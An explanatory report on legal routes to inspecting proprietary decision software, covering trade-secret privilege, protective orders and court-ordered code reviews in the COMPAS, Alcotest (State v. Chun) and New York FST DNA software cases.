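# Legal rights to inspect automated decision software, and what they imply for oversight of frontier AI

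## Trade secrets, decision software and the legal routes to inspection

Decision software is any program whose output determines or heavily influences a decision about a person, such as whether a prisoner gets parole or whether a DNA sample points to a suspect. Private companies write much of it, and many refuse to show how it works because they say the details are trade secrets. Defendants, journalists and regulators have asked courts and legislatures to override these refusals, sometimes successfully. The companies that build the most advanced AI models now face similar demands, and the older disputes provide the precedents.

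In July 2016 the New York parole board denied parole to Glenn Rodríguez, who had served twenty-six years in prison, the last ten without a disciplinary infraction. The board cited his high score for prison misconduct on COMPAS, a risk-assessment program made by Northpointe. Northpointe treated the weight of each input, and the model that combined them, as trade secrets, so neither Rodríguez nor the board could tell how the program had produced the score. *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), by Rebecca Wexler, who then worked for the Legal Aid Society of New York City, reports that an evaluator had wrongly answered "yes" to question 19, on whether the prisoner appeared to have notable disciplinary issues. By comparing his results with those of fellow inmates, Rodríguez learned that one man's score had dropped from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale when an evaluator changed only that answer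 to "no". When Rodríguez went back before the board in January 2017, the old score was still on file.

People seeking inspection usually ask for source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers write for a program. Rodríguez needed only the weight of one question. Both can be trade secrets. Under US federal law, information qualifies if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it out.

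A patent stops everyone else from using an invention for twenty years, whereas a trade secret can last forever but lets its owner sue only people who obtain it improperly, for example by spying or fraud. A rival who works out the same thing independently is not liable. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) likewise allows people to take apart and test a product they lawfully hold, unless a legal duty forbids it. These rules concern competitors, while the law of evidence determines whether a court may order the owner to show the secret to someone on trial. In court, the owner may invoke a trade-secret privilege, which allows them to resist disclosure unless the need for the information or the risk of injustice prevails. The directive also keeps the two matters separate, leaving intact any national or EU rule that requires owners to disclose secrets to the public, authorities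 or courts for reasons of public interest.

### Five routes to inspection

A person or body that wants to see inside decision software has five main legal routes, and each is open to different people.

- Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit or prosecution at which one side can obtain evidence from the other. Only the parties to the case can use it, though they can also subpoena outsiders such as a software vendor.
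- Constitutional due process is available to people whose life, liberty or property the government proposes to take. They can argue that a fair procedure includes a look at the program behind the decision.
- Freedom-of-information law lets members of the public, with no stake in any case, ask a public body for records it holds.
- A right of access to personal data belongs to the individual whose data an organisation processes. In the European Union it extends to information about the logic of certain automated decisions.
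- Inspection under statute belongs to the regulator that the legislature has named, which need not wait for an injured person to complain.

Trade secrecy can obstruct any of these routes, but in different ways. The Federal Bar Association (2019) describes confidential commercial information as having a "qualified privilege" in US civil discovery, and notes that the Supreme Court has treated the trade-secret exemption in freedom-of-information law as analogous. In practice, however, a judge in a lawsuit can give a document to one expert and forbid that expert to share it, while an agency that releases a record under freedom-of-information law has in effect released it to everybody. A valid trade-secret claim therefore tends to prevent any disclosure under freedom-of-information law. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* finds that open-government law falls short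 of its own goals where the government uses algorithms.

### How a US court handles the objection

A dispute over electronic arithmetic tutors shows the procedure most clearly. In *Centurion Industries, Inc. v. Warren Steurer and Associates* (1981), heard by the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, the patent holder Centurion wanted to see the software inside teaching machines made by Cybernetic Systems. Cybernetic, which was not a party to the patent suit, objected that the software was a trade secret.

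The owner must first establish that the information is a trade secret and that disclosure might do harm. The party seeking disclosure must then show that the secret is relevant and necessary to its case. If it fails, the court should refuse the request. If it succeeds, the judge weighs the need against the likely injury and decides what safeguards should go with disclosure. Centurion won at each stage because its experts could not form an opinion on infringement, or answer the other side's experts, without knowing how the machines worked.

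The first step, identifying a trade secret, is fairly easy for an owner. The Sedona Conference, a legal research body, advises that a court can protect a credibly identified trade secret without first ruling conclusively on whether it is one. Blanket claims of harm are harder to sustain. The Federal Judicial Center's *Confidential Discovery*, a guide for judges, cites appeals rulings that require the party seeking protection to justify it for each document.

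The judge's main task is to choose safeguards, which go into a protective order, a court order that limits who may see the material and how they may use it. The order in Centurion's case required Cybernetic to produce its software records to one named lawyer, at Cybernetic's own office in Albuquerque. That lawyer could show them only to federal courts and to experts who would testify, and had to give Cybernetic twenty days' written notice of each expert's name. The transcript stayed sealed, and Centurion could use what it learned only in that lawsuit.

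The test has changed little since. In July 2025 the Federal Circuit applied it in *Buergofol GmbH v. Omega Liner Company, Inc* (2025) to the recipe for a plastic film and refused to block disclosure to the opponent's outside attorney. The owner feared a leak, but the court would not overturn the trial judge's balancing of interests based on "conjecture that an individual might violate the protective order". Appeals courts overturn these decisions only for abuse of discretion, which gives trial judges wide latitude and partly explains why some requests for software have been granted and similar ones refused.

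Both of those cases were disputes between businesses. In a criminal case, the defendant ordinarily has to show that evidence held by someone else is likely to be relevant. Once a court treats the evidence as privileged, the defendant often has to show that it could be necessary, which is hard to do for a program the defence has never seen, as Washington Monthly points out. Courts have defined this burden in different ways. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), for example, the New Jersey Appellate Division used a four-factor test of "particularized need". Criminal courts are already familiar with protective orders as a safeguard. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Protective Orders Governing Discovery* (2025) lists trade secrets among the things these orders protect in federal prosecutions, and adds that an order speeds up disclosure because prosecutors no longer have to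 redact every item.

### Who gets to look

The narrowest form of access is in camera review, in which a judge examines the material in private. The trial judge in the Buergofol dispute did this before ordering anything further. In camera review suits questions such as whether a document is relevant, but it works badly for software because few judges can read code and the party seeking access has no one present to look for faults.

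The next form of inspection is by an expert, or a lawyer with an expert, under a protective order. Defendants usually ask for this form. The expert can test the program with a particular case in mind but cannot share the findings with other defendants unless the order allows it.

A regulator can look across many cases and return when the software changes, but its right to publish what it learns is less clear. The law blog Written Description (2022) explains that lawyers have generally believed US federal agencies may not publish secrets that companies give them, and that a 1948 statute seems to make it a crime for federal staff to do so. The legal scholar Christopher Morten disputes how broadly that ban applies. Kapczynski (2022) discusses older, largely forgotten Supreme Court cases that rejected trade-secret claims when they conflicted with the public's right to know.

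Public disclosure is the widest form, and even partial disclosure can be useful. PredPol, a company whose software forecast where crimes would occur, published a general description of its algorithm in January 2016. Researchers at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group rebuilt the algorithm from that description and ran it on police records. Even with crime spread evenly through a city, the algorithm sent officers back to areas already over-represented in the records, and the arrests that followed seemed to confirm the forecast. The fault lay in the data, so someone who read only the code might well have missed it.

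### Wexler's case against the privilege

At least twenty-one US states have written a trade-secret privilege into their rules of evidence, and many other courts recognise one without a statute. Wexler's *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) argues that criminal courts should not recognise the privilege. Judges could still issue protective orders, but the owner of a trade secret would have no special power to keep evidence from the accused altogether.

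Part of the argument is historical, and Pamela Samuelson retraces it in her Jotwell review of the article. Early courts recognised no trade secret privilege, because they put finding the truth above protecting a witness's commercial secrets. In the early twentieth century the evidence scholar John Wigmore argued for a privilege in civil cases, and Judge Learned Hand argued against it. A model code of evidence adopted Wigmore's view, but only for civil litigation. In 1991 California became the first state to extend the privilege to criminal cases, and its legislature meant to stop secrets from leaking to the public during trials. No appellate court used the privilege to keep source code from a defendant until 2015. On this account, a court is mistaken if it treats the criminal privilege as long-settled law, and judges can abolish the privilege in states where they created it.

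The other part of the argument concerns who is asking for disclosure. In a civil suit between competitors, disclosure could give one side the information in dispute. A criminal defendant is very unlikely to start selling forensic software. Courts can already refuse abusive requests and seal disclosed material, so the privilege adds little to an owner's protection. In Wexler's view, it also harms defendants and protects owners more than trade-secret law itself would.

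Vendors reply that they need secrecy to fund development. Mark Perlin, who developed the DNA-analysis program TrueAllele, has told courts that if defence experts could see the source code, others could reverse-engineer it and learn the secrets that keep the company solvent. A brief from Upturn, a nonprofit that supports disclosure, cites Perlin's statements that the company had invested millions and that independent review posed an unacceptable financial risk. Courts have often accepted such arguments. The ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* lists New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington among the states whose courts have refused defence requests for forensic source code on this ground.

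Wexler responds by citing competing products. TrueAllele's main competitor, STRmix, offers defendants its code under a protective order, and its developer says the business depends on training and support. HunchLab, which competed with PredPol, used only open-source algorithms and code. Ram (2018), in *Innovating Criminal Justice*, similarly concludes that good criminal justice tools do not need secrecy. Ram has also pointed to prizes and government grants as other ways to pay for them.

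This evidence is suggestive but thin. A few firms that sell training or a convenient interface can open their code without losing much, but a firm whose whole value is in its model might lose more. The vendors' argument also has a gap, because it describes what competitors would do with the code, and a protective order exists to keep the code from competitors. Wexler concedes that people break such orders, and that in a small field the defence's expert may be a competitor. Coca-Cola once gave up disputed points in a contract case rather than obey an order to produce its formula. But a Justice Department article reviewed hundreds of federal investigations and prosecutions for trade-secret theft over almost twenty years, and found none that appeared to have led to a secret becoming public. That record is weaker evidence about misuse by a single expert, which might never be discovered. Still,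 it puts the burden on vendors to show that protective orders fail in practice, rather than cite a general fear of leaks.

Members of Congress have twice proposed making Wexler's rule federal law through the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, according to Wexler's curriculum vitae (2025).

Secrecy can serve purposes other than protecting commercial value, and a protective order addresses those less completely. Tax authorities, for example, do not want evaders to know what triggers an audit. Commercial and law-enforcement motives can also overlap. When the Harris Corporation sought federal certification for the Stingray, a device that imitates a phone tower to collect data from phones, it asked for confidentiality on both grounds. The article *Law Enforcement Privilege* proposes that courts give police secrecy only as much weight as the police had given it, through their own safeguards, before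 the dispute arose.

### The limits of source code

Wexler asks who may see the code. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), written by computer scientists and lawyers, argues that disclosing the code is often neither sufficient nor necessary to show that an automated decision was fair.

Access to source code is insufficient, first because reading code is a poor way to predict what a program will do. The Heartbleed bug, a common programming error that exposed much of the internet, sat for two years in open-source software that anyone could read. Programs also depend on other software and on their surroundings, even the time of day, and none of that appears in the code under review. Machine learning makes prediction harder still, because the program derives its decision rule from data and the code shows only the learning method.

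Running the program helps, but testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs. Rice's theorem also shows that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Analysts can still prove particular properties of particular programs, and this is far easier if the designers planned for it.

Publishing a rule also does not prove that an official used it. Kroll and colleagues give the example of the US visa lottery. Even if the government released the whole program, each run would draw different random numbers, so outsiders could not reproduce the result, and a corrupt official could rerun the program until a favoured applicant won.

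They argue that disclosure is often unnecessary because cryptography can provide the missing assurance. Before any applications arrive, the agency publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule, which works like a sealed envelope. Nobody can read the rule, and the agency cannot later replace it. For each decision, the agency then issues a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed rule gives this outcome for this applicant's data, without revealing the rule or the data. If the process needs chance, the random numbers come from a source that no interested party controls.

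This gives an applicant procedural regularity, the assurance that the same rule, fixed in advance, applied to everyone. It doesn't ensure that the rule is a good one. Kroll and colleagues make the same point about software verification generally, which can prove that a program matches its specification, but the specification may still be unlawful or unwise. COMPAS could have come with a valid proof that it scored Rodríguez by the standard formula, even though one of the inputs, the answer to question 19, was wrong.

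Their argument also supports vendor secrecy less than its slogan suggests. They rank black-box testing, in which the examiner sees only inputs and outputs, as the weakest way to understand a system. They prefer white-box testing, in which the examiner also sees the internals and uses them to choose tests. The cryptographic tools work best when designers build them in from the start. For systems that lack them, the authors suggest that lawmakers could require disclosure of code and inputs, at least to courts.

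## New Jersey's breath-test machine: source code review in State v. Chun

New Jersey's highest court ordered disclosure of this kind in 2007, for a machine that measures the alcohol on drivers' breath. A New Jersey driver whose blood contains 0.08 percent alcohol or more is guilty of driving while intoxicated. When the court heard the case, a first offender at 0.10 percent or more lost their licence for at least seven months instead of three. One printout could therefore determine both guilt and penalty. By 2008, police in seventeen of the state's twenty-one counties used the Alcotest 7110, made by Draeger Safety Diagnostics. Twenty people arrested in Middlesex County argued that courts should not admit its results. *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (Hoens, 2008), the court's unanimous opinion, describes the machine and its software in detail.

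A driver blows into the Alcotest twice, at least two minutes apart. The machine measures the alcohol in each breath both by how much infrared light it absorbs and by the electric current it produces in a fuel cell, which gives four readings in total. If the readings agree within a permitted range, called the tolerance, the machine reports the lowest and drops the third decimal place, so that 0.089 becomes 0.08. If they don't, the driver gives a third breath.

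### Draeger's refusal and the terms of the review

In December 2005 the Supreme Court took the case over from the lower courts and appointed Michael Patrick King, a retired appeals judge, as special master to hear evidence and report back. The court put the sentences of most first offenders on hold while he worked. In February 2006 King ordered the State to give the defendants the machine's software and source code and to lend their lawyers three machines, according to *Judge releases findings regarding Alcotest DWI machine* (2007), a repost of his first report.

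Draeger was not a party to the case and regarded the code as proprietary. King proposed a standard protective order and invited the company to join the proceedings. Draeger declined, and refused to disclose the source code under any circumstances. King concluded that he could count the refusal against the machine's reliability, but he went ahead without the company. He heard eleven witnesses for the State and two experts for the defence over four months, and reported in February 2007 that the Alcotest was reliable, subject to several changes.

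Draeger then asked to join the case after all, and the court let it in that March. The defence lawyer Evan Levow pointed out, in an account quoted in Slashdot's *Court Orders Breathalyzer Code Opened, Reveals Mess*, that this made the company subject to the court's orders. When the court heard argument in April, the defendants complained that King had to rely on black-box testing with samples of known strength. The judges saw "rather considerable force" in the view that it hardly matters how a machine gets its answers if they are reliably right. They sent the case back for a code review anyway, because constitutional rights were at stake and Draeger was now available to supply the code.

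The New Jersey Supreme Court's 2007 order in *State v. Chun* set up the review and limited it to whether the software reliably analysed, recorded and reported breath tests. To protect Draeger's secrets, the code would go to an independent software house, which would have ninety days to report, and the defendants would pay for the review. The two sides could not agree on a firm, and King told the court he was not well equipped to choose one, so the court let each side hire its own. The defendants chose Base One Technologies and Draeger chose SysTest Labs.

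The firms reached different conclusions. King heard ten more days of testimony, including from Brian Shaffer, the Draeger programmer responsible for the code. In November 2007 King again found the machine reliable, with further conditions. The Supreme Court adopted both of his reports with modifications in March 2008.

### What the code contained

Draeger had consistently claimed that the infrared and fuel-cell measurements were completely independent, but near the end of his testimony, Shaffer disclosed that they were not. An ageing fuel cell reacts more slowly, and the machine stops measuring before the reaction has finished, so the reading comes out too low. The software checks for this problem, called fuel-cell drift, by testing a solution of known strength before the driver blows. If it detects drift, it raises the driver's fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between the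 two measurements. For example, if the infrared reading is 0.100 and the fuel-cell reading is 0.092, it could add up to 0.002 to the fuel-cell reading.

Neither software house had noticed this correction. The defendants argued that the code might contain other hidden ways of inflating results. The court agreed that the discovery undercut Draeger's marketing, but did not agree that it made the machine unreliable. The correction restored only part of what an old fuel cell missed, and in many tests the fuel-cell reading was higher than the infrared reading, which would not happen if the software always raised it towards the infrared figure. As a remedy, the court ordered the State to recalibrate every machine twice a year, so that technicians would replace worn fuel cells sooner.

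The defendants also challenged the way the software calculates the infrared result. It takes a reading every quarter of a second, averages the first two, then averages that result with each new reading in turn. After four readings the weights are 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, so the last reading counts as much as the other three combined. A summary of the defence findings reprinted in Splice Today's *You Broke It!* (2009) wrongly said that the first reading counted most. The defendants were right that the calculation is not a true average. It also tends to give a higher figure than a plain average would, because the alcohol in a breath increases as the person exhales. The court accepted the method because the last air exhaled comes from deepest in the lungs and best reflects the alcohol in the blood.

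Draeger had also disabled a feature that shuts the machine down after a catastrophic error. A defence expert thought that without it the machine might print a false result, but could not explain how. The experts agreed that the machine would most likely get stuck in an endless loop and stop responding. The court wanted the feature turned back on but saw no reason to doubt earlier results.

The broadest complaint was about the quality of the programming. Defence counsel reported in the *Summary of the Software House Findings for the Source Code* that Base One had found 19,400 potential errors. Counsel also reported that SysTest agreed the code was badly written and followed no defined standard, although SysTest found no sign that anyone had meant to misdirect the results. The court treated most of these criticisms as matters of style and declined to impose a programming standard. A count of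 potential errors is weak evidence because it includes any departure from good practice, whether or not it could change a reading. Only one of the faults before the court could produce a wrong result.

That fault was a buffer overflow, which happens when a program tries to store more data than it has set aside space for. Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, identified it, and Shaffer admitted introducing it. A test with three breaths produces six readings, but Shaffer had allowed space for four. The second and third fuel-cell readings do not fit, and while the third ends up intact elsewhere in memory, the second gets altered. If the second fuel-cell reading was the lowest of the six, the machine reports the next lowest instead, which makes the driver's result too high.

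### Correcting a three-breath result

All six readings still appeared correctly on the printout, so prosecutors could recalculate the result by hand. But the court first had to decide how closely the readings from two breaths must agree, because the State had quietly relaxed that rule.

New Jersey had long required breath tests to agree to within 0.01. In 2003 a trial judge in an earlier Alcotest case, *State v. Foley*, misdescribed the tolerance as ten percent in either direction, which doubled it. Thomas Brettell, who directed the State's forensic laboratory, knew that the judge's statement was mathematically wrong, but the State still had Draeger reprogram the machines to use the wider limit, partly because critics had complained that the Alcotest required a third breath too often. After the change, third breaths nearly disappeared in Middlesex County. One of the State's own experts estimated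 that a proper limit would require extra breaths from about 5 percent more people, and the court noted that a third breath might have cleared some of them. This fault probably affected more drivers than the buffer overflow did. King had recommended a narrower limit in his first report, before any outside reviewer had seen the code.

The court's replacement rule starts from the mean, *m*, of the four readings from two breaths. The breaths agree if every reading lies between these limits:

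- lower limit: the smaller of 0.95*m* and *m* − 0.005
- upper limit: the larger of 1.05*m* and *m* + 0.005

The fixed margin of 0.005 applies to means below 0.10, and the percentage applies above that, where all breath measurements are less precise. For a test with three breaths, the court adapted a formula Shaffer had devised. It compares the third breath with the first, then with the second. The driver's result is the lowest reading from the breaths that agree, truncated to two decimal places. If the third breath agrees with neither of the others, the test has no valid result.

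Suppose a driver produces these readings:

| Breath | Infrared | Fuel cell |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.104 | 0.103 |
| Second | 0.082 | 0.079 |
| Third | 0.084 | 0.083 |

The first and third breaths have a mean of 0.0935, which gives limits of 0.0885 and 0.0985. All four readings fall outside, so these breaths do not agree. The second and third have a mean of 0.082 and limits of 0.077 and 0.087, and all four readings fall inside. The lowest is 0.079, so the correct result is 0.07, below the legal limit. A machine with the buffer overflow error would miss the 0.079 and report the next lowest reading, 0.082, as 0.08, which would make the driver guilty.

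Taking the lowest of the six readings could give the wrong result. In the court's example, the first breath measures about 0.03 and the next two measure between 0.085 and 0.092. The first agrees with neither of the others, so the correct result is 0.08.

### What changed

The State had to do these calculations for every pending case and put them on the court record, where a judge would check them. If a driver had given two breaths that failed the narrower tolerance, prosecutors could no longer use the printout to prove that the driver was over the limit. The court also ordered a central database of test results, open to defendants once the State had removed personal details. The State had to notify the state bar association directly of any future software revision and give public notice specific enough to show what was changing. Draeger had to offer defence lawyers training on the machine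 at a reasonable price.

The court also ordered the State to arrange a new version of the software that fixed the buffer overflow, restored the narrower tolerance and turned error detection back on. The new version also had to lock the code so that only Draeger could alter it, and print the version number on every report.

Draeger and the State wrote a new version, but the State then said that installing it would make the database unusable. In September 2013, in *State of New Jersey v. Jane H. Chun*, the New Jersey Supreme Court released the State from all of the software changes. Police could keep using the old version as long as prosecutors kept applying the worksheets. The court had ordered the State to act "forthwith" five years earlier, and it now accepted a permanent manual correction for an error that everyone agreed was real. The recalibration, database and notice requirements stayed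 in force.

### Was the review worth it?

The State could fairly say that the review confirmed the results of black-box testing, because opposing experts had gone through the whole program and found one error that could change a result, in a small minority of tests. The defendants could say that this error could lead to the conviction of a driver who was under the limit, and that two judges had already found the machine reliable.

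Both accounts are accurate, but the defendants' account better explains why access mattered, because each defendant faces conviction on a single test, however reliable the machine is across thousands. Checks using solutions of known alcohol concentration were unlikely to expose the overflow, because the machine measured each breath correctly and erred only when it combined three of them. The review also improved the remedy. King had suggested excluding every three-breath result as one option, but once Shaffer had explained exactly what the error did, the court could correct those results instead.

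The case offers less support for code review alone. Two firms read the program and both missed the drift correction, which came to light because King called the programmer as a witness. An expert on the vendor's side found the overflow while examining the code because the court had ordered a review. *Chun* still became a precedent for inspecting other forensic software, and the New Jersey Appellate Division relied on it in *State v. Pickett*.

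Minnesota drivers obtained code on a larger scale, with a similar outcome. In 2006 Dale Underdahl asked for the source code of the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, a breath-test machine made by CMI. The state's supreme court declined to block the request, and judges later granted similar ones in more than 4,200 cases. One judge then heard the reliability challenges together. The drivers' own reviewer, Computer Forensic Services, concluded that the machines gave valid measurements, although other defence experts criticised their self-testing and their detection of interference from mobile phones. *In Re* (Anderson 2012), decided by a divided supreme court in June 2012, upheld the use of all numerical results and kept evidence about the alleged code defects out of individual trials that relied on such a result. The drivers won only on the "deficient" label, which was unreliable without other evidence because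 a version of the software could apply it to an adequate breath if the person blew extremely hard. *Breath Tests* (Denning 2013) describes the six-year dispute as mostly a victory for the State. In both states the code handled ordinary tests well but failed on unusual ones.

### State v. Cassidy and the missing thermometer check

A much larger failure in New Jersey involved the machine's calibration, not its code. To calibrate an Alcotest, a police coordinator heats solutions of known alcohol strength to about 34 degrees Celsius, roughly the temperature of breath, and uses the vapour as a reference. If a solution is too cool, it gives off too little alcohol, and a machine calibrated on it will later give drivers readings that are too high. The State's procedure therefore required the coordinator to check each solution's temperature with a separate thermometer whose accuracy was traceable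 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement standards.

In 2016 prosecutors charged Marc Dennis, a State Police coordinator, with skipping this check and falsely certifying that he had followed the procedure. Machines he had calibrated had taken breath samples from 20,667 people. One of them was Eileen Cassidy, who had pleaded guilty based only on an Alcotest result and now asked to withdraw her plea.

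In *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (Timpone, 2018), the State argued that the thermometer was unnecessary because the machine had two temperature probes of its own, no other state using the Alcotest required a traceable thermometer, and ten things would have to go wrong at once to spoil a calibration. The special master in this case, Joseph Lisa, found that three fairly minor errors could be enough. Draeger had made and calibrated both probes, so the thermometer was the only independent check on temperature. In November 2018 the Supreme Court adopted his findings and ruled that results from machines calibrated without the thermometer were inadmissible. It vacated Cassidy's conviction, although she had died by then, and relaxed the five-year deadline for other drivers to challenge their convictions.

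In *Chun*, the court had relied on calibration as one of its safeguards and doubled how often the State had to do it. Reading the source code could not have revealed that a technician would skip a step, and flawless software would have given the same doubtful readings. Similarly, according to Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Decision casts doubt on ‘thousands’ of OUI cases* (2017), a Massachusetts judge reviewing the Alcotest 9510, the successor to the 7110, found the source code sound but approved the state laboratory's methods only from September 2014 onwards.

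Finding the affected drivers was also difficult. When Thomas Zingis faced a heavier sentence in 2018 because of an earlier conviction, prosecutors argued that he could not be one of Dennis's cases because the State had never sent him a notice. Noriega (2024), in *State v. Thomas Zingis*, reports that the State had failed to identify or notify everyone affected. Prosecutors who want to rely on a conviction from 2008 to 2016 must now check it against the calibration records.

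New Jersey has since also adopted the Alcotest 9510, but its courts have not completed a comparable statewide review. In 2023 the Supreme Court chose the case of one driver, Colleen Cunningham, to test the new machine's reliability. Arguments over who would pay for her experts took up most of the next two years. *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters* (Blee, 2025) contains the order that ended the case. Cunningham did not qualify for help from the public defender, and the court refused to make the State pay. She withdrew her challenge, and in December 2025 the court dismissed the case and let prosecutions based on the 9510 resume. Other defendants can still contest the machine if they can afford the experts.

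## New York City's DNA software: a hidden function found after a court order

Governments also write decision software, and they can keep it as secret as any vendor does. The DNA laboratory of New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool, or FST, to interpret samples that contain several people's DNA, such as a swab from a gun that more than one person has handled. Two of its scientists, Theresa Caragine and Adele Mitchell, invented the method, consultants wrote the code, and the city owned the software. The laboratory used FST in about 1,350 criminal cases from 2011 until it began phasing the program out in January 2017. About fifty other jurisdictions, as far away as Montana and Texas, paid the laboratory $1,100 a sample for DNA analysis, according to *Negligent DNA Testing Has Affected Thousands of New York Criminal Cases*, a ProPublica investigation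 republished by Pacific Standard.

Laboratories used to report many such mixtures as inconclusive, or say only that they could not exclude the suspect. FST instead produced a number, sometimes in the millions. The head of the DNA prosecutions unit in Queens called it "devastating in court", and defence lawyers say that most defendants with unfavourable results pleaded guilty.

### How FST weighed a mixture

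A forensic DNA profile lists the variants, called alleles, that a person carries at certain locations in their DNA. FST used fifteen locations. Everyone has two alleles at each, one from each parent, so a sample with more than two at most locations probably came from more than one person. In a small or damaged sample, some alleles go undetected and stray ones appear. FST used the amount of DNA and the assumed number of contributors to estimate how often this happened, then compared the mixture with the suspect's profile. Coyle and Watters note in *Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* that it made no allowance for the DNA that relatives share.

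The result is a likelihood ratio:

LR = Pr(E | Hp) / Pr(E | Hd)

Here E is the DNA evidence, Hp is the prosecution's hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the sample, and Hd is the defence's hypothesis that an unknown, unrelated person did. A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution, and one below 1 the defence. According to *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019), the laboratory described ratios between 1 and 10 as "limited" support for the prosecution's hypothesis, between 10 and 100 as "moderate", between 100 and 1,000 as "strong", and above 1,000 as "very strong".

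A likelihood ratio is easy to misread. A ratio of 156 means that the DNA evidence is 156 times more probable if the suspect contributed to the sample than if he did not. The probability that he contributed also depends on the other evidence. If that evidence left him as one of 1,000 equally likely candidates, a ratio of 156 would raise the probability from 0.1 percent to about 13.5 percent.

FST calculated a ratio for each location and multiplied the ratios together, assuming that the alleles at one location are statistically independent of those at another. It repeated the calculation with allele frequencies for four population groups (Asian, Black, Caucasian and Hispanic), and the laboratory reported the lowest of the four results.

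Multiplication gives a single location a lot of influence. In this invented example, with only four locations, location C favours the suspect:

| Location | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| A | 4 |
| B | 3 |
| C | 0.05 |
| D | 1.5 |
| Total with all four | 0.9 |
| Total without C | 18 |

With all four locations, the evidence very slightly supports the hypothesis that the suspect contributed. Without location C, the laboratory would report moderate support. Dropping a location with a ratio above 1 would instead lower the total.

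### The order in United States v. Johnson

New York State's DNA Subcommittee, a panel of scientists that approves forensic DNA methods, unanimously recommended FST in 2010 without access to its source code. Defence lawyers then spent years trying to get the code. New York courts apply the Frye standard, which admits a scientific method only if the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. At a Frye hearing in Brooklyn between 2012 and 2014, the defence obtained the laboratory's test results but not the program.

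Defence experts criticised FST's design. Bruce Budowle, an architect of the FBI's national DNA database, testified that FST wrongly assumed that all mixtures of the same size had lost information or picked up contamination in the same way. Ranajit Chakraborty, who had voted to approve FST as a member of the subcommittee, said he would now vote no. Judge Mark Dwyer excluded the FST evidence in November 2014, but almost every other judge continued to admit FST results.

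A federal gun case led to the code's disclosure. In April 2015 police searched the Bronx apartment of Kevin Johnson's former girlfriend, where he sometimes stayed, and found two guns behind the refrigerator. FST gave likelihood ratios of 156 for Johnson's DNA on one gun and 66 million on the other. His lawyers asked for the source code, and the government refused, saying the software was a "proprietary and copyrighted" tool belonging to the city.

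Federal courts use the Daubert standard, under which the judge directly assesses whether a method is reliable. In summer 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni ruled that the code was relevant and admissible at least for a Daubert hearing, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports. She ordered the laboratory to give the code to the defence under a protective order that barred the lawyers and experts from sharing or discussing it.

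Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist at a forensics consulting firm in Ohio, examined the code for Johnson. He found a function that discarded data without notifying the user, and wrote that the correctness of FST's behaviour "should be seriously questioned". Prosecutors withdrew the DNA evidence days before the Daubert hearing, so no judge in the case ruled on his findings. Johnson pleaded guilty anyway in May 2017 and was sentenced that August to 28 months, nearly all of which he had already served.

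### What the function did

The programmers had named the function CheckFrequencyForRemoval. For each location, it added up the population frequencies of the alleles found in the mixture. If the total reached 97 percent in any of the four population groups, the function deleted that location from the mixture and from every profile in the comparison. FST then calculated the likelihood ratio from the remaining locations, and its report did not show that any locations had been deleted.

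A location like this usually provides little evidence, because the mixture contains nearly all the common alleles and most people's DNA would fit it. But it can matter a great deal to a suspect who carries a rare allele that the mixture lacks, because the allele's absence is evidence that he did not contribute.

The function appears to have been a workaround. The laboratory began using FST in April 2011 and took it offline almost immediately. A laboratory official later testified that the program had produced a negative likelihood ratio, which is mathematically impossible. The frequencies of all the alleles at a location should add up to 100 percent, but FST's totals for the observed alleles could exceed that, leaving a negative share for the rest. The function deleted any location near the limit, which avoided the problem without correcting the frequencies.

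The laboratory ran a performance check on the revised program and was using it again by July 2011. It did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission about the change. Eugene Lien, an assistant director, said in a 2017 affidavit that the change did not affect the program's methodology and so needed no approval. Clarkson University's *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* says instead that the function contradicted the method the laboratory had described in testimony and scientific papers.

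### The unsealing

At first the public could read only a heavily redacted version of Adams's findings. In July 2017 ProPublica requested the code under public-records law. The medical examiner's office refused, saying disclosure would endanger the security of its computer systems, and rejected an appeal in August. On 25 September ProPublica, with help from a Yale Law School clinic, asked Caproni to lift her protective order.

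The office did not oppose the motion. Its general counsel told the judge that the office stood behind FST and that the redactions had worsened public misunderstanding of the code. In October Caproni lifted the order, and ProPublica published the code along with two unredacted affidavits. ProPublica had no stake in the prosecution, but the court gave it access to code that an agency had refused to give it under public-records law.

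The laboratory had little to lose by then, because it had already stopped using FST on new cases and no other laboratory had adopted the program. A vendor still selling its software would probably resist much harder, so the unsealing is of limited use as a precedent.

### Measuring the effect

Publication allowed outsiders to measure the function's effect. Matthews and colleagues, a group that included Adams and defence lawyers, ran FST with the function on and then off. They used the 439 mixtures of two or three people's DNA from the laboratory's own validation study, where the true contributors were known. The function removed at least one location in 104 of the mixtures, or 23.7 percent.

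To test how this could affect an innocent suspect, they compared each of forty affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to it, making 28,000 comparisons. They concluded that dropping data skewed the ratios in the wrong direction, upwards for people who had not contributed and downwards for those who had.

There is only weak evidence that this led to more false inclusions, meaning ratios above 1 for people who had not contributed. Turning the function on created five false inclusions and removed four according to the paper's text, or five according to its detailed tally. By that tally, FST made 23 false inclusions in 28,000 comparisons whether the function was on or off. The verbal description of the result moved towards exclusion 73 times and towards inclusion 43 times. Matthews and colleagues describe a skew in the ratios themselves, but with or without the function, about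 99 percent of the ratios for non-contributors were so low that the laboratory would have called them very strong support for the defence.

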